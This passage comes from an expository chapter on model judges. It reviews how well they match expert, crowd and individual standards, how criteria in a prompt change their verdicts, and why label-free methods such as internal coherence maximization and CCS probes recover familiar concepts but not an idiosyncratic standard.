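A judge may already know a specialist standard. The poems about the sun gave no hint of what their reader wanted, but doctors publish guidelines, and lawyers and editors write handbooks. Drafting manuals, for example, explain why a contract should keep repeating "the Vehicle", and a large model has probably seen several of them. A judge that has learned a standard from such texts can apply it without labelled examples, so we cannot prove that it must fail and can only test whether it does.

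A judge may have learned a specialist rule and still apply its usual preferences when asked which text is better. Specialists may also rely on judgment they have never written down.

### Physicians and model judges

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. One physician asked what size separates a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass. OpenEvidence and three general models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answered every question.

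Physicians in the matching specialty then compared two of the answers without knowing which systems had written them. They rated the pair separately on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The 149 physicians, from 36 states, made 1,156 comparisons and preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria. On accuracy, when physicians saw the text without citations, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude (−1.5) and Gemini (−2.1) were nearly tied, and GPT-5.5 came last at −21.1.

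The three general models then judged the same pairs. Their prompt told them to act as an expert US physician and listed the five qualities, but it gave no labelled examples. To compare a judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Four systems form six pairs, so the five qualities give 30. If there were no ties, the averages correspond to these counts:

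| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Jury of several models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

With only four systems, swapping two neighbours lowers tau on one quality from 1 to 0.67. A judge could lose that much on accuracy by putting Gemini above Claude, although the physicians' own ratings barely separate them. A high tau can also be due to chance, since a random order reaches 0.67 or higher one time in six. Averaging over five qualities helps less than it seems to, because the qualities are closely related. The physicians put OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on every one.

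A longer ranking provides stronger evidence. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare hypotheses that 15 models proposed from incomplete evidence in fields such as finance and biomedicine. Adding a set of reference answers as a sixteenth entry made 120 pairs to order. The judge's instructions listed six criteria, and its judgments aligned strongly with those of human experts.

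The clinical judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. They disagreed mostly about the other three, and some of these disagreements have an explanation unrelated to medicine. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians liked them least. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning.

The physicians' ratings were noisy too. When two physicians rated the same pair, their answers fell within one point of each other on a five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the quality being rated. Random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. The study has no repeat ratings and no model trained on the physicians' choices, so it can't separate the effect of a missing medical standard from noise and self-preference. It does show that a general model's ranking of clinical tools is a poor substitute for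 the specialists'.

OpenEvidence had a stake in the outcome. It supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 1.2% did so. The researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Physicians with OpenEvidence accounts favoured its answers more strongly than those without, but both groups preferred them.

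### Human-written literature reviews

A second test found a clearer gap between experts and a judge. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers to compare drafts of literature reviews. People wrote some of the drafts and nine AI systems wrote the rest. Each researcher judged drafts on topics in their own area.

The researchers agreed with one another 86.1% of the time on which draft would make the better starting point. Qwen3-235B, a zero-shot judge, agreed with them 60.6% of the time, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the judge because it could earn only half credit when the researchers named no winner. The researchers evidently shared a standard that the judge applied badly.

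Most of Qwen's error came from underrating the human-written reviews, which the experts ranked first of the ten entries and Qwen ranked eighth. Its ranking of the nine AI systems differed from the experts' only in two swaps of neighbours, so it had enough of the experts' standard to rank machine-written reviews. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Qwen mistakes the fluency of model-written text for quality.

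Checking Qwen against a second model would not have exposed the problem, because DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with Qwen about 75% of the time, more often than the experts did. When Qwen's prompt included comparisons labelled by experts and research suggestions from human drafts, the rank correlation between its ratings of the ten entries and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792. That result is no longer zero-shot, but it shows that the model could apply more of the standard than it had without help.

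### Experts and crowdworkers

Sometimes a judge agrees with specialists but not with other raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

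Narayanan had the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct score the same summaries. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. If the scores were normally distributed, which is only roughly true, the model would agree with the experts on about 69% of pairs and with the crowdworkers on about 51%, which is close to chance.

Using a larger model didn't close the gap. From the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' average scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did.

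Yet the crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since each one's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Their scores varied with the article, but the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variation, no more than expected by chance. For the experts, it explained 18% to 34%. The crowdworkers' labels are therefore almost useless for judging which system writes better summaries, and checking that the raters were consistent wouldn't reveal this.

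It is unclear why the experts and crowdworkers differed. Both groups received the same instructions, but the experts scored in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers scored once and alone. The result therefore doesn't show that lay readers in general judge summaries this way. But because the two groups differed, a claim of "agreement with humans" means little unless it specifies which humans.

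### Creative writing

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate literary taste. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of model-written texts, in genres from poetry to advertising. They screened out texts with serious errors and pairs that differed greatly in length, so that creativity, style and emotional effect would decide the winner.

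The researchers hired 11 annotators through an annotation service, trained them for eight hours, and had them score each text from 0 to 3. A competent but predictable text earned a 2, and a 3 required real originality. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. The labels therefore reflect the standard of a trained panel with a scoring guide, and novelists or ordinary readers might choose differently.

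The zero-shot judges were instructed to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. The table compares four of them with three reward models from the RM-R1 family, which write out their reasoning before choosing.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
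| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Zero-shot judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zero-shot judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | Zero-shot judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Zero-shot judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The study's 14 zero-shot judges, all from 2025, averaged 53.9% across the two languages. Ying and colleagues treat that as no better than guessing, but at least two judges differed from chance by more than the margin of error. Doubao clearly agreed with the panel more often than chance across 1,200 pairs, where the margin is about 3 points, and o3 agreed less often than chance on the 600 Chinese pairs, where it is about 4 points.

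Ying and colleagues credit the best reward model's success to its written reasoning. But the two related models also reason before choosing, and both did worse than Doubao on English. Reasoning didn't reliably help the zero-shot judges either, as o3's scores show. Something else must distinguish RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, and its training data are an obvious candidate. It may have learned from similar comparisons of creative writing or seen only general preference data, and the benchmark scores fit both explanations. In the first case, the 81.8% shows how much such comparisons help. In the second, most of this panel's standard can be learned without them, and a better zero-shot judge might do as well.

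The paper also reports that reward models' scores vary widely in some genres, ranging from 18.2% to 90.0% on Chinese poetry. Nearly every score in that genre is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that it contained only 11 pairs.

### When experts write the criteria

Judges can come much closer to specialists who have written down what to look for. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and several models read answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and marked whether each criterion was present. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

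$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of marks on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater marks half the criteria as present, $p_e$ is 50%, and a kappa of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of marks.

The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini, and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On this task, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini could therefore stand in for a second expert.

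The job was easier than the one in the clinical study, however, because a professional had already decided what mattered. One criterion was whether an answer discussed a particular section of the US tax code, and the professional had given it a weight between −10 and 10. The professionals were also told to write criteria that most readers would judge alike. The kappa figures show that the models could apply an expert's checklist, which judges don't always do even when they have one. They don't show that the models would have written the same checklist or chosen the same answer without it.

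Experts can reach different results when they score documents with a rubric than when they compare them directly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either compared the documents in pairs or scored them with an expert-written rubric. The 51 lawyers picked the document meant to be better in 66.9% of direct comparisons. Their rubric scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Documents of different levels received the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric criteria.

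One explanation is that lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to put into a rubric. Another is that they preferred longer documents. The better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker ones to reverse this, and estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. But length can be part of legal quality, since careful treatment of exceptions takes space, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage was bias.

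Model judges also recovered the intended order better by comparing than by scoring, but their orders didn't always match the lawyers'. For direct comparisons, the average rank correlation with the lawyers was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Each task had only three levels to rank, so swapping two adjacent levels cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

### When experts disagree

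A preference judge can learn a profession's standard only if members of the profession share one. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, not because their standards differed.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on the same six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The small model Llama-3.1-8B tried to predict each expert's exact scores, and its defaults were much closer to some experts' scores than to others'. Without examples, it was right 34% of the time for one expert and 2% for another. Fine-tuning on a few of each expert's scores left accuracy at 34% for the first expert but raised it to 29% for the second.

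The experts also described how they assigned scores. Lin and colleagues edited the model's weights to imitate each expert, once using only the expert's professional background and once adding these descriptions. Adding the descriptions lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. People may be poor at describing their own judgment, especially since these experts wrote their descriptions after scoring. The editing method may also have made poor use of the text, and the study tried only one method on one small model.

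When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest changed by one point. The sample may have been tiny, since the reported percentages are all multiples of one-eighth. A one-point change doesn't necessarily affect which of two proposals an expert prefers, so pairwise choices may be more consistent than scores.

Agreement among experts can also vary with the question. The researchers in LitReview Arena agreed strongly with each other about which draft was more useful overall, but only 55.6% of the time about which had better suggestions for future research. On that second question, Qwen agreed with them 62.0% of the time. When a judge matches experts as well as they match each other, the comparison gives no evidence that it lacks a standard they share, though it may still be a poor judge.

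Having experts label the same items again can show whether those who disagree are careless or each apply a different standard consistently. If they are consistent, the task is again to predict individual preferences. A judge that knows all the law still can't choose between a short memo and an exhaustive one without knowing which partner at the firm will read it.

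## Stating the standard in the prompt

The easiest way to tell a judge which memo the partner wants is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "prefer the shorter memo", which requires no labels. Whether this works depends on how closely the judge follows the sentence and how well the sentence describes what the partner wants.

### Real comparisons with both possible winners

In the pineapple-essay experiment, stating the criterion raised the best judges' accuracy from chance to about 90%. But Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate the dataset of over 20,000 pairs, and they say the right answer was rather easy to see once a judge had the criterion.

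Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, started with 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses. They used only creative and everyday requests that don't call for technical accuracy. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them, so the losing response might well have suited someone else.

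For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria for a reader who would prefer response A and another for a reader who would prefer B. A typical set had four or five criteria, such as a preference for concise answers. Each pair then became two test items, one for each set of criteria. The right answer is the response the criteria favour, so in one of the two items it is the response the visitor rejected.

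The table gives pairwise accuracy on 980 comparisons, on topics that Jia and colleagues had kept out of training:

| Judge | Visitor's choice is right | Rejected response is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no criteria | 59.5% | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without criteria | 64.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, criteria in the prompt | 86.2% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criteria in the prompt | 95.1% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
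| GPT-4.1, criteria in the prompt | 95.7% | 89.3% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to follow criteria | 97.0% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The first two rows must average 50%, because the accuracy bound for a blind judge is 50% when each response wins once. Training without criteria raised the model's agreement with the visitors by five points, and so lowered its agreement with anyone of the opposite taste by the same amount.

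If we take the last row as the ceiling, putting the criteria in the prompt closed just over two thirds of the gap for Qwen3-4B. For GPT-4.1, it closed about 90% of the same gap, although the ceiling comes from a different model.

All three prompted judges did worse when the criteria favoured the rejected response. GPT-4.1 lost about 6 points, Qwen3-4B about 8 and Gemini about 12. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the judges' earlier training, which taught them what most people like. The model trained to follow criteria did equally well on both halves, so the criteria must have contained enough information. This counts against another possible explanation, that GPT-4o struggled to find good reasons for preferring the weaker response.

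The two columns also give a range for how often a judge switched to the right winner when the criteria switched. GPT-4.1 was right on both versions for between 85% (95.7 + 89.3 − 100) and 89.3% of the pairs. For the prompted Qwen3-4B, the range is 65% to 79%.

Jia and colleagues call their trained judges *customizable reward models*. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, but theirs reads the criteria $c$, the request $q$ and both responses together:

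$$P(B \succ A \mid c, q) = \sigma\big(r(c, q, A, B)\big)$$

When trained to score one response at a time, the same model had an accuracy of 78.4% and 76.0%, lower than prompting without training. A criterion such as "more detailed" is hard to apply to a response on its own.

This training uses labels, but none from the user whose standard the judge will apply. The model reached 97.6% and 97.0% on kinds of criteria it hadn't seen in training, so it seems to have learned to follow criteria in general. A new user would only have to write their own criteria.

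### Criteria written with the answers in view

A real user would probably get less accurate results. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses, so it could mention whatever set them apart, and the judge's task was close to working out which response GPT-4o had described. If only one of two poems rhymes, the criteria can ask for rhyme, but a person describing their taste in advance may not think to mention it.

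Nobody asked the visitors whether GPT-4o had inferred their reasons correctly, and no real person held the reversed preferences. The trained models may also have adapted to GPT-4o's phrasing, since GPT-4o wrote the criteria for both training and testing.

Jia and colleagues tested less helpful sets of criteria on the reversed items. Cutting each set to about two criteria lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 89.3% to 83.5%, and adding about two irrelevant criteria lowered it to 82.2%. Replacing some criteria with ones that favoured the other response reduced it to 72.1%, while the trained 4B model still reached 93.5%.

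The last version resembles a common situation, in which each response has something the user wants. To keep the labels unchanged, Jia and colleagues left most of the original criteria in place and treated all criteria as equally important. The correct response is therefore the one that most criteria favour, although a real user might care about one criterion more than all the others combined.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of hindsight by having annotators write criteria after reading only the request, not the responses. For each of 1,147 pairs from existing preference datasets, the annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no questions about what a good response must do. For the request "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", one question was whether the response points out that the interest rate is missing.

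| Judge | No criteria | Criteria the model wrote | Criteria people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Written criteria can help a lot even if their writer hasn't seen the responses. A few are often enough, since Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per request and 85.3% with eight.

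The judges were much worse at writing the criteria themselves. For the savings question, a model's criteria checked the arithmetic, which favoured a response that had assumed a 3% rate. Generating more sets of criteria didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sets and 46.8% with 32.

The gains would be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the benchmark was built to include pairs that mislead judges, such as those where the worse response is much longer or better formatted. A reviewer also removed subjective criteria, so the result applies to standards that several people can agree on, and one person's taste may be harder to put into words.

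### A judge may not follow the text

Bagaria and colleagues tested a small judge with reversed medical criteria, and it changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another. The judge was deciding whether a single response met a criterion, not choosing between two responses.

Nearly all of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" under both wordings (824 of 832 for responses by Gemma and 646 of 677 for responses by Llama). Some of these may be correct. For example, if "advises the patient to see a doctor" is reversed to "advises the patient against seeing a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors meets neither criterion.

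The judge was also bad at reading the responses. In the companion test, which changed the response instead of the criterion, 17.8% of the verdicts moved in the wrong direction. The low figures are therefore only weak evidence that the judge's own preferences interfered with its verdicts.

Larger models can also resist a stated standard, particularly on subjects where developers have trained them heavily. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 models classify requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy, then changed the policy. A new policy might permit sexual content, for example, or count even neutral information about violence as unsafe. They define a judge's *steerability* as the share of verdicts that change between policies $s$ and $s'$:

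$$\text{Steer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i \mid s') \neq f(x_i \mid s)\big]$$

Steerability should be compared with the share of requests whose correct answer changes under the new policy. If that share is 30%, a perfect judge has a steerability of 30%, and a judge with a higher score must have changed some verdicts it should have kept.

Alloula and colleagues found that the judges were generally unlikely to follow a policy that departed from their defaults. They were better at using new facts. When the prompt explained slang and events from after July 2024, the judges' average F1 score rose by 0.06, or about 10%. It seems easier to fill a gap in a judge's knowledge than to override what it learned firmly in training. Judges will probably follow a request for short memos more readily than a new definition of safety.

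Some judges identify a requirement but don't apply it. One request in RubricBench was for complete replacement code. The judge noted that one response lacked it, but still chose that response for its better explanation.

Reversing the standard stated in the prompt is a useful test of whether a judge follows it, but judges also change their verdicts for no reason. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this by reversing only the numbers in a rubric, so that 1 instead of 5 meant "excellent". The scores should have stayed the same after being converted back to the original scale.

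On a set of news summaries, reversing the scale lowered Gemma-4-31B's agreement with its own scores by 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by only 4. When Kim and colleagues ran the original rubric twice, Gemma repeated 98% of its scores and GPT-5.4 repeated 86%. Agreement between the original and reversed scales was 81% for Gemma and 82% for GPT-5.4, so that measure alone would make them look equally reliable. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement was lower with the reversed scale than in a repeat run in 34 of 35 cases.

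### The text may not decide

A judge can follow every word of a standard and still have to guess. In the example from Pan and colleagues of two answers about getting to campus, the rubric permits both of these weightings:

| Criterion | Met by | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
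| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A's lead is the total weight of the criteria it meets minus the total weight of those B meets. Under the first weighting, that is

$$0.35 + 0.35 - 0.15 - 0.15 = 0.40$$

and under the second it is −0.40. Pan and colleagues consider a winner justified only if the lead has the same sign under every weighting the rubric permits. Here it doesn't, so the judge should either decline to choose or state which weighting it has assumed. A new student comparing their options might want A, and someone late for a lecture might want B.

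The benchmark TradeoffBench tests whether judges recognise when criteria favour different responses. When the prompt already listed which response won on each criterion, judges with reasoning almost always followed an instruction to leave such conflicts undecided, while judges without reasoning often named a winner anyway.

The task was harder for reasoning judges when they had to read the responses themselves. Under the same rule, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 84 of 400 judgments on conflicting pairs, Qwen3.8-27B in 31 and GPT-6.1-sol in none. But when the prompt had no rule for handling trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the 400, usually without mentioning the assumption it had made.

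The user doesn't always have to give exact weights. Pan and colleagues tried a looser statement on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared responses on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. Suppose each criterion may have between 20% and 40% of the total weight. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, A has at least 60% of the weight and wins under every permitted weighting. If two favour A, one favours B and the fourth favours neither, the two for A could have 20% each and the one for B 40%, which leaves the responses tied.

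This range increased the share of comparisons with a justified winner from 78.0% to 80.5%. The newly decided winners contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs without a conflict. The researchers chose the range, so a range chosen by the user might do better.

Labels can also supply the weight given to each attribute. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different overall winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of an attribute, excluding two judges with severe position bias. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2%). Still, judges often disagree on the winner because they weigh the same differences differently.

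Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and used labels to learn how much each attribute should count. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. For four of the judges, they also selected the six attributes with the largest learned weights. Learning weights for these six worked better than naming them in the prompt for three judges and was 0.07 points worse for the fourth. With 32 labels per dataset, two of the four judges did slightly worse than with none, but with 256 all four improved, by 1.7 to 4.1 points.

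### Choosing between more words and more labels

Some people can't describe their standard well enough for a judge to apply it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted 13 new choices by each person. It was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions and 74% with the earlier choices. Two well-selected earlier choices were as useful as the instructions.

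The difficulty was mostly in writing the instructions. When Claude wrote a description based on a person's 13 choices, it predicted 73% of their new choices. People's own instructions were also shorter, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546 for Claude's descriptions.

Results varied widely from person to person. The earlier choices worked better for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. When asked, only 56% of those for whom the methods differed picked the better one, which isn't reliably better than chance. Lotteries have far fewer features than memos, so these figures may not carry over to memos. Still, it is safer to test a written standard than to rely on its author's confidence in it.

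Whether to write more in the prompt or collect more labels therefore depends on whether the person who holds the standard can write it down, and whether the judge's verdict reverses when the written standard is reversed.

The second question takes less work to answer because it needs no labels. Whoever sets up the judge can run it on the same pairs with the standard, with its opposite, and with the standard again. For the partner's memos, the opposite would be "prefer the longer memo". The opposite standard should reverse the verdicts on nearly every pair where the lengths clearly differ, and the repeat run should match the first. If the verdicts don't reverse, adding more words to the prompt is unlikely to help, and the better options are a different judge or training on labels.

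If the verdicts do reverse, the next step is to compare them with a small sample of the partner's own choices. If they match closely, the sentence is enough. If not, the partner should look at the pairs the judge got wrong and try to say why they chose differently. An explanation such as "short, unless it leaves out a deadline" can go into the prompt. If the partner is sure which memo is better but can't say why, more labels are needed.

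## Whether a model can supply the missing labels itself

Labeling takes people's time, and on some tasks nobody can give reliable labels. *Label-free elicitation* means training or steering a model on a task using only labels the model produces itself. If it worked for every standard, the partner would never have to label a memo, and a model could oversee work that people can't check. The best-known method is internal coherence maximization (ICM). Wen and colleagues tried it on the poems about the sun, and it did no better than guessing.

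### How internal coherence maximization works

ICM starts with a pretrained model that has had no instruction or preference tuning, and with unlabelled claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It then searches for the true/false labels that fit together best.

The first part of the score, *mutual predictability*, measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The model gets every other claim with its current label as examples in the prompt, and it assigns a probability to the label of the claim left out. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to

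$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

where $D$ is the labelled set, $x_i$ a claim, $y_i$ its label and $\theta$ the pretrained model. The second part, the *consistency check*, counts contradictions, $I(D)$. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, for example, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

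$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that hacking unit tests (cheating the checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse of that. With invented probabilities, three ways of labelling the claims might score as follows:

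| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the rest | $P$ | $I$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The first two sets are equally free of contradictions. The first wins because the model already associates honesty and correct code with harmlessness. But the third set scores best of all, since "true" is easy to predict when every example says "true", and the penalty for contradictions is small. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.) For this reason, the search also repairs contradictions directly:

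1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may be new or already labelled.
3. Have the model predict its label from all the other labelled claims.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways of labelling both claims and keep the one with the higher score.
5. Accept the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on.

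Suppose the search began by randomly labelling "5 + 5 = 8" as true. When it reaches "5 + 5 = 10", it can keep the old label and mark the new claim false, or swap the two. The swap fits better with other correct sums, so the search can correct an early mistake. It also accepts some changes that lower $U$, which helps it escape poor solutions. With the paper's settings, it accepts a five-point drop in $U$ 61% of the time on the first step and about 2% of the time on the thousandth.

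### Success on familiar concepts

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and tested them on new items. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning on reference labels and on labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave as a zero-shot judge. The reference labels were the true ones, except on Alpaca, where they came from crowdworkers.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
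|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

On Alpaca, each crowd label in the training data came from one person, while each test label was the majority choice of four people. The labels ICM beat were therefore noisy, and more careful ones might have done better. The blog task is the most striking result because human annotators scored only about 60%.

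In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's preference data. They used ICM to label about 6,000 comparisons, trained an initial reward model on those, and used that model to label the rest of the nearly 400,000. They then trained the final reward model on the full set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels.

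A later version replaced this experiment with one on 5,000 comparisons. ICM did slightly better than human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Human labels helped most on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels reached 66% and most of the other reward models were near chance. A chat assistant trained with the label-free Sonnet reward model matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, though it was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

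### Why it cannot find an unfamiliar standard

These successes are compatible with the chance result on the poems. A pretrained model already has concepts of correct arithmetic and helpful answers, and the prompt named the one to use. It also has a concept of a good poem, but that concept didn't include the imagined reader's standard. ICM can bring out a concept the model already has, but it can't determine which concept someone wants.

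*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of an objective closely related to ICM's. It concludes that the apparent supervision comes from information already in the pretrained model, which makes some sets of answers more probable than others.

In their example, a model expects 30% of people to put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use mayonnaise. They have mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with each of the four combinations at 17.5%. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are therefore each 35% likely, which makes them more likely than mayonnaise. Yet the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, at 30%. ICM's version of the score also favours this pair, because mayonnaise on the fries makes mayonnaise on the burger certain. Even a perfect search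 would therefore give the wrong answer for someone who wanted ketchup.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the method requires the true labels to be more coherent, under the pretrained model, than an average set of labels drawn from that model. Otherwise it may produce answers that are coherent but false. There is no reason to expect this condition to hold for an idiosyncratic preference. A reversed convention is worse, because the wanted labels then resemble the second row of the table about honesty, and the search should favor their exact opposite. Base models also inherit different values from pretraining, so two of them might produce different labels for the same pairs.

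Making a model's answers cohere can even introduce a standard that nobody requested. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrite its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time with its other answers in view. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe this example as lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

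### A proof about arbitrary features

The worry goes back to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They studied Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), which Clymer and colleagues also tested in GENIES. For each question, CCS trains a small classifier, called a probe, to give a probability $p^+$ when the text ends in "yes" and $p^-$ when it ends in "no". It minimises

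$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second rewards confidence. Suppose $h$ is 1 if the question has some yes-or-no property, such as containing the letter "z", and 0 otherwise. Setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes the first term $[h - h]^2 = 0$. The second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. An irrelevant property can therefore achieve zero loss, just as truth can.

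The proof shows that such a probe exists, but training might not find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding the word "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods then predicted the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. Many CCS probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

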